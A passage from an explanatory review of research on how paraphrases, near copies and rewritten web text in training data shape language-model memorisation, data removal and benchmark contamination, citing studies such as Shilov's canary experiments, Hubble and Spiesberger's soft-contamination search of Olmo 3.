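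The training experiments behind this theory provide less direct evidence than the gradient measurements. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in and called this a worst case. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models but increasingly raised the loss of larger ones. The researchers did not delete an original and measure what a model had already learned from its variants, so the consequences for removal are inferred from the gradient measurements.

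### Which documents influence an answer

Influence functions provide earlier evidence from much larger models. An influence function estimates how the probability of a given answer would change if the developer added one more copy of a document to the training data. It uses the same inner product of gradients, with a correction for curvature, which is how fast the gradients themselves change as the parameters move:

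influence of z on x = g(x) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training document, x is the answer with its prompt, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated this for models of up to 52 billion parameters and searched part of the training data for the most influential passages.

In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages often shared only a few tokens with the answer. For a school arithmetic problem about selling clips, one top passage was a court document about the clips that hold up an elevator car. For the same problem, a top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model contained worked sums about how many friends each of four girls has. For simple facts, however, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the information needed.

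Influence also crossed languages more easily in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two English prompts, then translated the prompts and answers into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated answers in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence grew with each larger model. Two prompts are a small sample, but the trend agrees with the rising alignment of translations that Kazdan and colleagues measured.

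A second result was that passages had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, their influence fell to nearly zero. The Marchetti paraphrase begins "Trieste was where Odile Marchetti", so it may do little to help a model complete "Odile Marchetti opened her first workshop in". It is better suited to a question that names Trieste and asks who worked there. How much of the learning survives a deletion therefore depends on the question as well as on the number of paraphrases.

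Influence was also spread over many documents. Grosse and colleagues scored each passage's influence on an answer, where a score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Among the eight answers they plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many training examples rather than a handful. If so, deleting any one source would have changed little, even if the training data contained no paraphrases of it.

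Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, partly confirmed the trend with models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger the model and the longer its training, the more often the influential passages actually stated the fact in question. But many still did not. They searched all 365 million passages of the training corpus in two ways, with BM25 and with a gradient method, then trained the largest model for one step on each passage found:

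| Search method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gradient method | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The passages that most influence an answer are thus often not the ones that state the fact. Some influential passages only made the answer a better guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top result was a biography of a different Alemayehu. A model might likewise guess an Italian city for Odile Marchetti from her surname, even if every paraphrase of her sentence had been deleted.

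More recently, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) disputed the idea that gradients mainly reflect meaning in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They wrote the questions from five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or JSON (a structured data format). Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had an alignment of about 0.4, after a correction for noise in the individual gradients, while those from the same benchmark in two different classes of format had an alignment of about zero. The pattern held in eight models of 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and from the earliest stages of pretraining.

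This result is compatible with Kazdan and colleagues' findings because of two features of the design. Kim and colleagues computed the loss on the answer alone, which may be a single letter, while pretraining computes it on every token of a document. They also averaged over pairs of examples from whole datasets, so most pairs contained two different questions. Their result shows that two arithmetic problems need not produce similar gradients, but they did not test two versions of the same problem.

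It does weaken the case for treating q as a fixed property of a model, since the format of a text clearly matters too. It also suggests that comparing gradients may not be a reliable way to find leftover variants. Kim and colleagues studied LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a target. When the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data. A search for copies of the Marchetti sentence could similarly return many short biographical sentences about other people.

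### More text, more near neighbours

Larger models train on more text, and the number of variants grows faster than the amount of text. Kazdan and colleagues randomly sampled between 10,000 and 100 million documents from web pages they had embedded, and measured the gap (1 minus cosine similarity) between each document and its nearest neighbour. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, the average gap would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number of dimensions. A power law of this kind fitted samples of up to about a million documents, but above 10 million the gap shrank much faster. The pages had already gone through deduplication, so these neighbours are texts that the software had left in.

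A simple probability shows how a corpus can look free of repetition in a small sample. By Kazdan and colleagues' approximation, the chance that a document in a sample of N has at least one partner with the same meaning is

1 − exp(−(N − 1) / K_eff)

With 100 million distinct meanings, the chance that a given document shares its meaning with another is about 1% in a sample of a million documents, 10% in a sample of 10 million, and 63% in a sample of 100 million. A developer who finds few paraphrases in a small sample should therefore expect many more in the full corpus.

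Near neighbours in an embedding are not always duplicates, as SemDeDup's templated pages showed, and they may not produce similar gradients either. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) found little correlation between semantic similarity and gradient similarity in instruction-tuning data. Texts with similar meanings can push a model in opposite directions, and unrelated texts can reinforce each other. This is relevant to how data can pass on traits without shared meaning. The number of near neighbours is best treated as a measure of how fast candidate duplicates accumulate, since only some of them will be effective duplicates.

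Kazdan and colleagues repeated the measurement on Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, where the departure from the power law came at about a tenth of the corpus size. They attribute this to a lack of semantic diversity in synthetic text, as one would expect when developers produce it by rewriting existing pages.

### Rewritten web pages

Developers now paraphrase web text on purpose, because good text is limited and models learn more from it when they see it in several forms. In WRAP (2024), an early method, a language model rewrites web pages for pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two versions of the technique, both applied to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In one, the model rewrites a page in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's, and in the other it turns the page's information into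 a conversation of questions and answers.

Developers use models to rewrite training data in large amounts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, rewriting models and source data, and uses the best combination to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents a rewriting method that is part of the system used to prepare a 7-trillion-token training set for Arcee AI's model AFM-4.5B. The paper reports that the choice of rewriting model made little difference and that good results did not require massive computing resources, so computing requirements are unlikely to limit the practice.

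Some methods rewrite the same pages repeatedly. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes one called SynPro. Developers train a model until it stops improving, then adjust the text generator by rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the model has not yet learned. They use it to rewrite the same human-written corpus again and add the results to the training data. After a few rounds, a page could easily have the five variants of the 60% example, written by a generator adjusted to produce the most informative text for that model.

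Deleting a page can leave behind paraphrases made before the removal request. Suppose a pipeline downloads a page containing the Marchetti sentence and rewrites it in both styles, and the developer adds the results to the training data. One of them might read: "Which city was home to Odile Marchetti's first glass workshop? Trieste, where she set up in 1931." Later someone asks the developer to delete the page. A search by web address finds the original, and a search by 8-grams finds both the original and any close copies. The question and answer stays in the data because it shares no run of eight words with the original sentence, and it teaches the same fact. It also names Marchetti before Trieste, the order that Grosse and colleagues found to matter when a user asks about her.

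None of the rewriting papers tests this sequence, but it follows from how the pipelines work. They are designed to keep the content of a page while changing its wording, so a good rewrite is nearly the worst case for a string search. The source of each rewrite is known when a model writes it, so a developer who plans for removal can simply store the source's identifier with every output and later delete all the versions together. Without that record, the developer has to find the rewrites by their meaning, as with any other paraphrase on the web.

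## Verbatim text that returns from near copies

Paraphrases can keep a fact in a model, but they do much less to preserve the model's ability to recite a passage word for word. Lightly edited copies preserve far more of that ability, and they remain common even in thoroughly deduplicated datasets.

### Early results from deduplication

Lee and colleagues provided the first good evidence that deduplication reduces recitation. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the web collection C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model wrote 100,000 texts with no prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorized if it was in a 50-token run that also appeared in the training data. After one pass through the data, memorized tokens made up 1.93% of the first model's output, 0.19% of the second's and 0.14% of the third's.

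Deduplication did not completely stop models from reproducing training text verbatim. Lee and colleagues gave language models the first 32 tokens of a training document from the C4 dataset. Even the two models trained on deduplicated versions of C4 continued the document correctly more often if it had duplicates in the original dataset. The researchers concluded that developers might need stricter deduplication.

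*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three models on passages grouped by how often they occurred in the original C4. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given the beginning, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, the model trained on the original data had memorized 3.6%, and the model trained without repeated 50-token strings had memorized 1.2%. Beyond about 100 repeats, deduplication no longer helped. The models had memorized significantly more of the passages with at least 408 repeats than of any less frequent group, although deduplication should have removed the repeats.

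Carlini and colleagues suspected that the software had missed some near-duplicates. That would explain why the most repeated passages were the worst affected, since a text that people copy hundreds of times is likely to pick up small changes.

The share of passages a model completes verbatim depends on the test. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. Among models of the same family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share by 19 percentage points.

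Exact matching also underestimates what a model remembers. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter that stopped a model from producing exact matches with its training data. Memorized information still leaked when they made small stylistic changes to the prompt, and sometimes when they made none. A model behind such a filter could change one word of a memorized sentence, writing that Odile Marchetti opened her first "studio" in Trieste, and reproduce the rest. The filter checked output rather than training data, but exact matching misses near copies in both.

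### Measuring what a near copy contributes

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a near copy adds to a model's memory of the original, which none of these experiments did. They used canaries, artificial passages that researchers put into training data to test for later. They generated 200 canaries of exactly 100 tokens each with Meta's Llama-2 7B. A coin flip decided whether each canary went into the training data, so about half did and the rest served as a comparison group.

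For each canary included in training, the researchers inserted the original and nine altered versions at random places in a public-domain book. They then continued pretraining an existing model for one pass through 100 such books, 8.8 million tokens in all. Most experiments used GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

The researchers measured how well the model had memorized the canaries using membership inference, a way to estimate from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. Their main version divides the model's loss on a canary by the loss of a second model that never trained on it. Dividing corrects for some texts being easy to predict anyway, and a low result suggests that the canary was in the training data. The overall score is the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen canary from the training data is rated more likely to have been in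 it than a randomly chosen canary from outside it.

The AUC alone does not reveal what the nine altered versions contributed, because it also depends on the model and the training settings. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted it into a number of exact copies:

1. Train a model on each canary with its nine altered versions, and record the AUC.
2. Train further models on 1, 2, 3 and up to 10 exact copies of each canary, and record the AUC for each.
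3. Find the number of exact copies, ν_eq, that would give the same AUC as the altered versions, interpolating between whole numbers.
4. Subtract the one exact copy that the altered set also contained, and divide by the number of altered versions.

The result is the exact duplicate equivalent:

ρ = (ν_eq − 1) / (10 − 1)

In one run, each altered version had 10 of its 100 tokens replaced, and the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies. The value ρ measures how much an altered version adds, from 0 for nothing to 1 for as much as an exact copy. Here ρ = 5.36/9, or about 0.60, so each altered version counted as about 60% of an exact copy.

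The conversion seems to work as intended. Three membership inference methods gave quite different AUCs, but all gave a ρ of about 0.45 when 20 tokens were replaced. Changing the learning rate also changed the AUC a lot but ρ only a little.

### Changed, inserted and shuffled tokens

The table gives the main results. The first two rows cover four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the other rows cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B.

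| Change to each 100-token copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 1 random token inserted after every token | 0.21 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Blocks of 10 tokens shuffled, order reversed for half of all pairs | 0.44 |
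| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore strengthen the model's memory more than one exact copy does. The fuzzy copy of the Marchetti sentence differs from the original in three of 15 words, or 20%, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.45. This estimate is rough because the canaries were several times longer than the sentence.

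The insertion results need a baseline, since a model could learn each 20-token piece without connecting them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by scattering the pieces at random through the training data, which gave a ρ of 0.48. With the pieces in order and one random token between them, ρ was 0.83, so the model must also have learned how they fit together. A search for shared 50-token strings would not match that version with the original. The researchers suggest that the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction, learns to ignore the random tokens, but they did not test this.

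Changing the order of tokens reduces a copy's contribution more than a little noise does. Reversing only one token pair in ten nearly halved it. Even thorough shuffling did not eliminate the contribution (ρ), which was 0.44 for shuffled blocks of 10 tokens, compared with 0.31 for the same blocks scattered separately. Shilov and colleagues call a model's ability to assemble a passage from overlapping fragments "mosaic memory".

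A high AUC does not mean that the model can recite a canary. Even after training on ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B could reproduce the second half of a canary exactly from the first half for only 4 canaries in 100, and a model twice its size could do so for 5. The researchers therefore also measured partial recitation with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how much two texts overlap in short runs of words. In the larger model, the average score was 0.06 after one exact copy, 0.31 after ten, and 0.17 after one exact copy and nine versions with 10 tokens replaced. The nine altered versions raised the score a little under half as much as nine more exact copies did. Scores varied widely between canaries, but near copies help a model to recite a text as well as to recognize it.

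### Why paraphrases add less

The paraphrases in the table contribute little to memorization. Replacing 15 tokens with random words makes a passage nearly nonsensical, yet ρ was still 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning.

Two further tests support the view that this effect owes little to meaning. Replacing 10 tokens with words that fit the context gave a ρ of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words, but replacing just five more tokens, again with fitting words, lowered it to 0.52. In the second test, the canaries were mostly gibberish to begin with, and ρ fell at about the same rate as more tokens changed, even though these passages had almost no meaning to preserve.

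The differences between paraphrasers fit the same explanation. Llama-3-8B's paraphrases shared an average of 7.7 four-token runs with the canary, compared with 15.5 for Mistral-7B's and 29.4 for GPT-4o's, and ρ rose in the same order.

The published figures allow a closer check on whether meaning added anything to the effect of shared wording. Replacing 25 tokens at random leaves 32.8 shared four-token runs, slightly more than in GPT-4o's paraphrases, but gives a lower ρ (0.29 instead of 0.34). The difference could be a small effect of meaning. But random words may themselves disrupt learning, and replacing 25 tokens with fitting words gives a ρ of 0.40. The ρ for GPT-4o's paraphrases falls between these two values, about where shared wording alone would put it.

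Even weak paraphrases add up. Thirty with a ρ of 0.13 would count for about four exact copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that memorization rises faster than the number of repeats, and that models seldom memorize passages that are rarely repeated. If so, weak paraphrases matter most for a passage that already has many copies.

### Near copies in a deduplicated dataset

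Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens, to see how common near copies are. Its makers had already halved the data by removing documents that shared too many 13-grams with others. More than 700,000 different 100-token passages still occurred at least 1,000 times each, because removing whole documents leaves shared passages in the documents that remain.

The researchers picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and looked for variants of them, using Levenshtein distance in tokens. Comparing every passage in the dataset would have taken too long, so they searched 5% of it and scaled up the counts. On average, a passage had about 4,000 variants within 14 edits, in addition to its 1,000 exact copies. Within 50 edits, it had more than 25,000.

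At up to 14 edits, ρ was between 0.6 and 1 in their experiments. The 4,000 variants would therefore have the effect of at least 2,400 exact copies, more than twice as many as the passage had. This estimate assumes that the effects of thousands of variants add up as those of nine do, which nobody tested. However, the estimate does not depend on artificial text. When the researchers repeated the canary experiment with real passages and variants from SlimPajama, ρ was 0.71 for variants within 10 edits, 0.67 for 21 to 30 edits and 0.32 for 41 to 50.

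Deleting every shared 50-token string, the usual next step, removes most of the closest variants. The researchers estimate that it would still leave about 2,500 variants per passage within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30. Even at a ρ of 0.3, below what they measured at these distances, 6,000 variants would have the same effect as 1,800 exact copies. Carlini and colleagues' suspicion now looks well founded, although they worked with a different dataset. The passages with the most exact copies also have many near copies that the software can miss.

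These counts describe text that is repeated very often. Examples include software licences with small differences in formatting, excerpts from books, and Wikipedia articles on French communes that share a template and differ only in the name and a few details. Passages with about 100 exact copies showed a similar pattern, with about nine variants within 20 edits for every exact copy. Shilov and colleagues did not count variants of randomly chosen text, but they did not expect many, and a private letter or an obscure sentence may have none.

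### Passages that return after retraining

The canary experiments added text to a model's training, whereas Liu and colleagues removed text and retrained the model. Their experiments are the most direct test of removal. They trained models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. To find memorized text, they gave each model half of the first 50 tokens of every training document and kept the passages for which it produced the other half exactly. The smallest model completed about 77,000 passages this way, and the largest about 176,000.

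The researchers then deleted these passages from the data and retrained each model. When they deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens, the retrained models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word (lingering completions). This share hardly changed with model size. It fell as the researchers deleted shorter matches, and when they removed every 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1%.

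Near copies account for most of the difference. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for passages fewer than 20 edits away from a random sample of lingering completions. Every completion had near copies, all of which had escaped the filter. The search took a lot of compute, so they checked only a few completions, but the result agrees well with the high ρ of lightly edited copies.

The last 1%, which remained after the strictest filtering, consisted mostly of predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The completions that remained after exact deletion included well-known quotations and other text that a model could hardly guess. Liu and colleagues confirmed the shift by giving the same passages to models trained on other data. These models completed a much larger share of the passages left after strict filtering than of those left after exact deletion. Any competent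 model can continue a list of numerals, so deleting more text would not help.

Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had reconstructed a distinctive passage from its meaning alone. In separate fine-tuning experiments, however, they showed that a model can still learn a text from data that has no long overlaps with it, and that larger models do so more easily.

### The Hubble models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. To study memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each standard model has a counterpart whose training data also contained book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other inserted texts. The researchers chose at random how many times to insert each text (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or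 256), so the omitted texts could serve as controls.

In one of their tests, they took pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words, added one sentence of each pair to the training data, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. With as few as four copies, the models began to favor the wording they had trained on. This difference has to come from the wording, since both sentences have the same meaning.

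Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases instead of exact copies. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the biographies and the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with a different paraphrase for each copy in the original design. They then tested the models on the original texts.

For the biographies, the result depended on how the researchers tested the model. In the easiest test, the model received a whole biography with one fact missing and had to choose it from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model always chose correctly after training on exact copies, and 89% of the time after training on paraphrases. But when it was given only the person's name, it was more accurate after training on paraphrases, at high numbers of copies. Varied wording had apparently taught it to connect the facts with the person, while exact repetition had tied them more closely to the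 surrounding text.

The researchers accepted a paraphrase only if a string search found every fact in it, so each name, date and email address appeared unchanged in every version. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a fixed phrase from varied surroundings, but not that it would recognize the same fact in other words.

Paraphrased exam questions had no measurable effect, and models of both sizes scored no better than chance on the originals after training on them. The difference from biographies may arise because a biography links its facts to a distinctive name, which a reworded exam question usually lacks. The models were also weak, and a model that cannot understand a question is unlikely to match it to a reworded version from its training data. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU without any inserted questions, when guessing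 gives 25%.

Other inserted texts showed how closely a model's memory can depend on the form of the text. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the models with a fill-in-the-blank version. The more copies of the questions they inserted, the worse the models answered. They also inserted chat logs in which users revealed their interests and habits. The models memorized the logs but did little better than guessing when asked to match a username with one of ten descriptions of a person.

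### Does memory follow wording or meaning?

Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase adds only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to a model's memorization of a passage as an exact copy does, and that most of this effect comes from shared words. Kazdan and colleagues found that as models get stronger, their gradients on texts with the same meaning become more aligned, even across languages. If training on a translation pushes a model in the same direction as training on the original, it is odd that a paraphrase adds so little.

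The two studies' numbers are compatible. Gradient alignment is roughly the ratio of a variant's effect to an exact copy's over one small training step, and ρ is a similar ratio over a whole training run. An alignment of 0.2 would thus correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.2, and could still be well above the alignment between unrelated pages. The two studies differ mainly in how they explain the overlap. Shared tokens may explain it for the English paraphrases but can hardly explain it for a Chinese translation.

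Much of that disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Membership inference tests how well a model predicts one exact sequence of tokens, and a paraphrase can teach little about most of those tokens. A gradient reflects everything a document teaches, including facts the model could later express in other words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed both kinds of learning in the same models. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on some of their documents about invented events and held back others about the same events. The models learned to recite the training documents but almost never completed a held-back one. They did become better at predicting the held-back documents and at answering questions about the events. The researchers acknowledge that some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the style of the invented texts. The biographies in Hubble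 show a similar split, since models trained on paraphrases were worse at filling a gap in the original text but better at answering questions from a name.

The distinction between recitation and more general ability is not always clear. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports clear signs of memorized training data in models' answers to reasoning tasks, where earlier research had found mostly generalization. But there is strong evidence that the documents that let a model recite a passage are those that share its wording.

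Training method could also matter, as Shilov and colleagues note. They added their canaries to finished models in a short final phase, which makes memorization more likely. Wei and colleagues found that a model forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of its training, and remembered texts from the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. Dilution also has a large effect. Among Shilov and colleagues' 8.8 million tokens, a simple loss-based test had an AUC of 0.61 for one copy of a canary and 0.94 for ten. For obscure book passages among 500 billion tokens, the AUC for the larger Hubble model was 0.54 for one copy and 0.73 for sixteen.

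Differences like these should largely cancel out in ρ, which compares variants and exact copies under the same conditions. Pretraining from scratch has not reversed the pattern. The Hubble models assigned higher probability to the exact wording they had trained on, and every lingering completion that Liu and colleagues investigated had near copies in the data. So continued pretraining is unlikely to be the main reason paraphrases have a weak effect.

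Fine-tuning seems to work in much the same way. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tries to predict which examples models of 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters will memorize. In datasets with many repeats, the number of exact and near copies accounted for most of the memorization. For two of the three models, these counts and simple features of the text predicted memorization better than losses or gradients did, in both chat logs and company emails. But the method finds near copies using MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, so it would have missed any paraphrases and cannot show what they contributed.

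Model size is harder to rule out. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrases only in GPT-Neo 1.3B, and gradients may depend most on surface form in models that small. They also compared three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but used near copies with replaced tokens instead of paraphrases. The smallest model responded slightly more to these near copies than the other two, which may mean that small models rely more on surface patterns. The Hubble biographies also suggest that size matters. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out the facts when asked, while the larger one could answer from a name alone in at least some tests.

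Paraphrases and translations may contribute more to verbatim memory in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters than in any of these models. A larger model might reconstruct more of a passage from its content, especially if the wording is predictable once the content is known. Researchers could test this by computing ρ for paraphrases and translations in models of increasing size, all pretrained from scratch. If larger models rely more on meaning and less on wording, ρ should rise with size even for a translation that shares no tokens with the original. If ρ stays low while the models get better at answering questions about the passage, a developer who only needs to prevent recitation can focus on removing near copies and leave the paraphrases in the data.

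## Reworded test questions in training data

A developer who wants trustworthy test scores has more reason to worry about paraphrases, since a reworded question may teach a model to answer the original even if the model could never recite it. The effect is also easier to measure with benchmarks than with songs or home addresses, because the developer knows exactly which questions to remove and can score the model's answers to see what it learned from leftover versions. Researchers can also train a model on duplicates of half the questions and test it on the other half to see whether it has learned the answers or something about the test as a whole.

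Scores are an imperfect measurement because they rise both when a model learns the test and when it acquires the skill the test is supposed to measure. A text that restates a test question may well teach the model both.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on reworded questions from tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Scores on the original questions rose, and the usual decontamination methods missed the reworded ones. The experiment did not show how many reworded questions from such tests appear in ordinary training data, or whether training on them also helps with other questions from the same test.

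Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call training on semantic duplicates of test questions "soft contamination".

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The search required a model with public training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3. They embedded a random 1% of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data, which its developers used for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the pretrained model into an assistant. They then looked for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), CodeForces (competition programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries solvable by reasoning), and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

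For each MBPP and CodeForces question, the researchers found the 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets that had the highest cosine similarity to the question. They took either the closest 100 of these or a random 100, and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check whether each text set the same task as the question or a harder task that included it. For CodeForces, a text that supplied the key insight could also count as a match. They then used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check these matches.

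The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that set the same task. It did worse when the test question was a special case of the training text, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did about 76% of CodeForces problems, with easier problems more likely to have one. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, and the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Most of the ZebraLogic duplicates were exact, and at least 49.5% of its puzzles appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and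 colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly reports and because they searched so little of the pretraining data. It is less certain that a figure is a lower bound when it counts any question with at least one match. In the hand-labelled sample, the MBPP judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If its errors were independent, it would have a 99% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of 100 unrelated texts. The second judge should have caught many of these errors, but the 100% figure is weak evidence on its own.

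The results for the closest matches are more convincing. When the researchers counted only those, about 90% of MBPP questions had a duplicate, far more than the judge's errors could explain. For CodeForces, the share was 28% and rose as they looked at more matches, but false matches are less of a concern there because the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in its sample.

### How different a duplicate can be

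Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This is much broader than a paraphrase. They sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

| How the training text relates to the test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word-for-word restatement | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
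| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the top three rows, 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, are duplicates in the everyday sense. For example, one MBPP question asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and a web page in the pretraining data has the same function in another programming language. Some of the CodeForces restatements in the fine-tuning data keep the original's characters and number limits but have tidier prose, and look as if a model rewrote them.

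Pairs in the bottom row are more debatable. One MBPP question is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. The judge matched it with an exercise on finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the programmer thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, a step that someone who knows the algorithm could easily miss.

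The 100% figure for MBPP partly reflects how basic its exercises are, since any large collection of code is bound to cover them. Training on such texts is not in itself cheating, just as it isn't cheating for a student to practise standard algorithms before an exam. The decisive question is whether that training raises a model's score without making it a better programmer.

### What published filters remove

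Spiesberger and colleagues also ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substrings (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-grams (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
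| Detector for copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at a threshold of 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from question length. A reworded competition problem often keeps a long line of number limits or sample input, which a substring search can find. An MBPP task is a single sentence, so a paraphrase may leave nothing for the search to match.

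The comparison understates the filters' performance in two ways. The Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed many of the easy matches before the search began. Also, the two items in most pairs are different problems, which string filters aren't meant to catch.

A fairer test counts only restatements and paraphrases in the same language, which make up about 25% of the CodeForces pairs. Even if the combined methods removed only pairs of this kind, they missed more than half of them. For MBPP, where such pairs make up about 21%, they missed nearly all. The embedding filter did no better than the string filters, which suggests that a strict threshold can cancel out the advantage of comparing meanings. Yoneda and colleagues report that their soft pattern search also finds training-data contamination that existing approaches miss.

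### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To see how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested the model on a related benchmark as a control: TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (Python problems) for MBPP. If a model improves on the held-back half of a benchmark but not on the control, they call the improvement "shallow generalization".

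All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers. Each benchmark has a single starting score, which serves for both halves.

| Benchmark | Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
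| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Clues shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| | Clues shuffled, categories replaced | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| | All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
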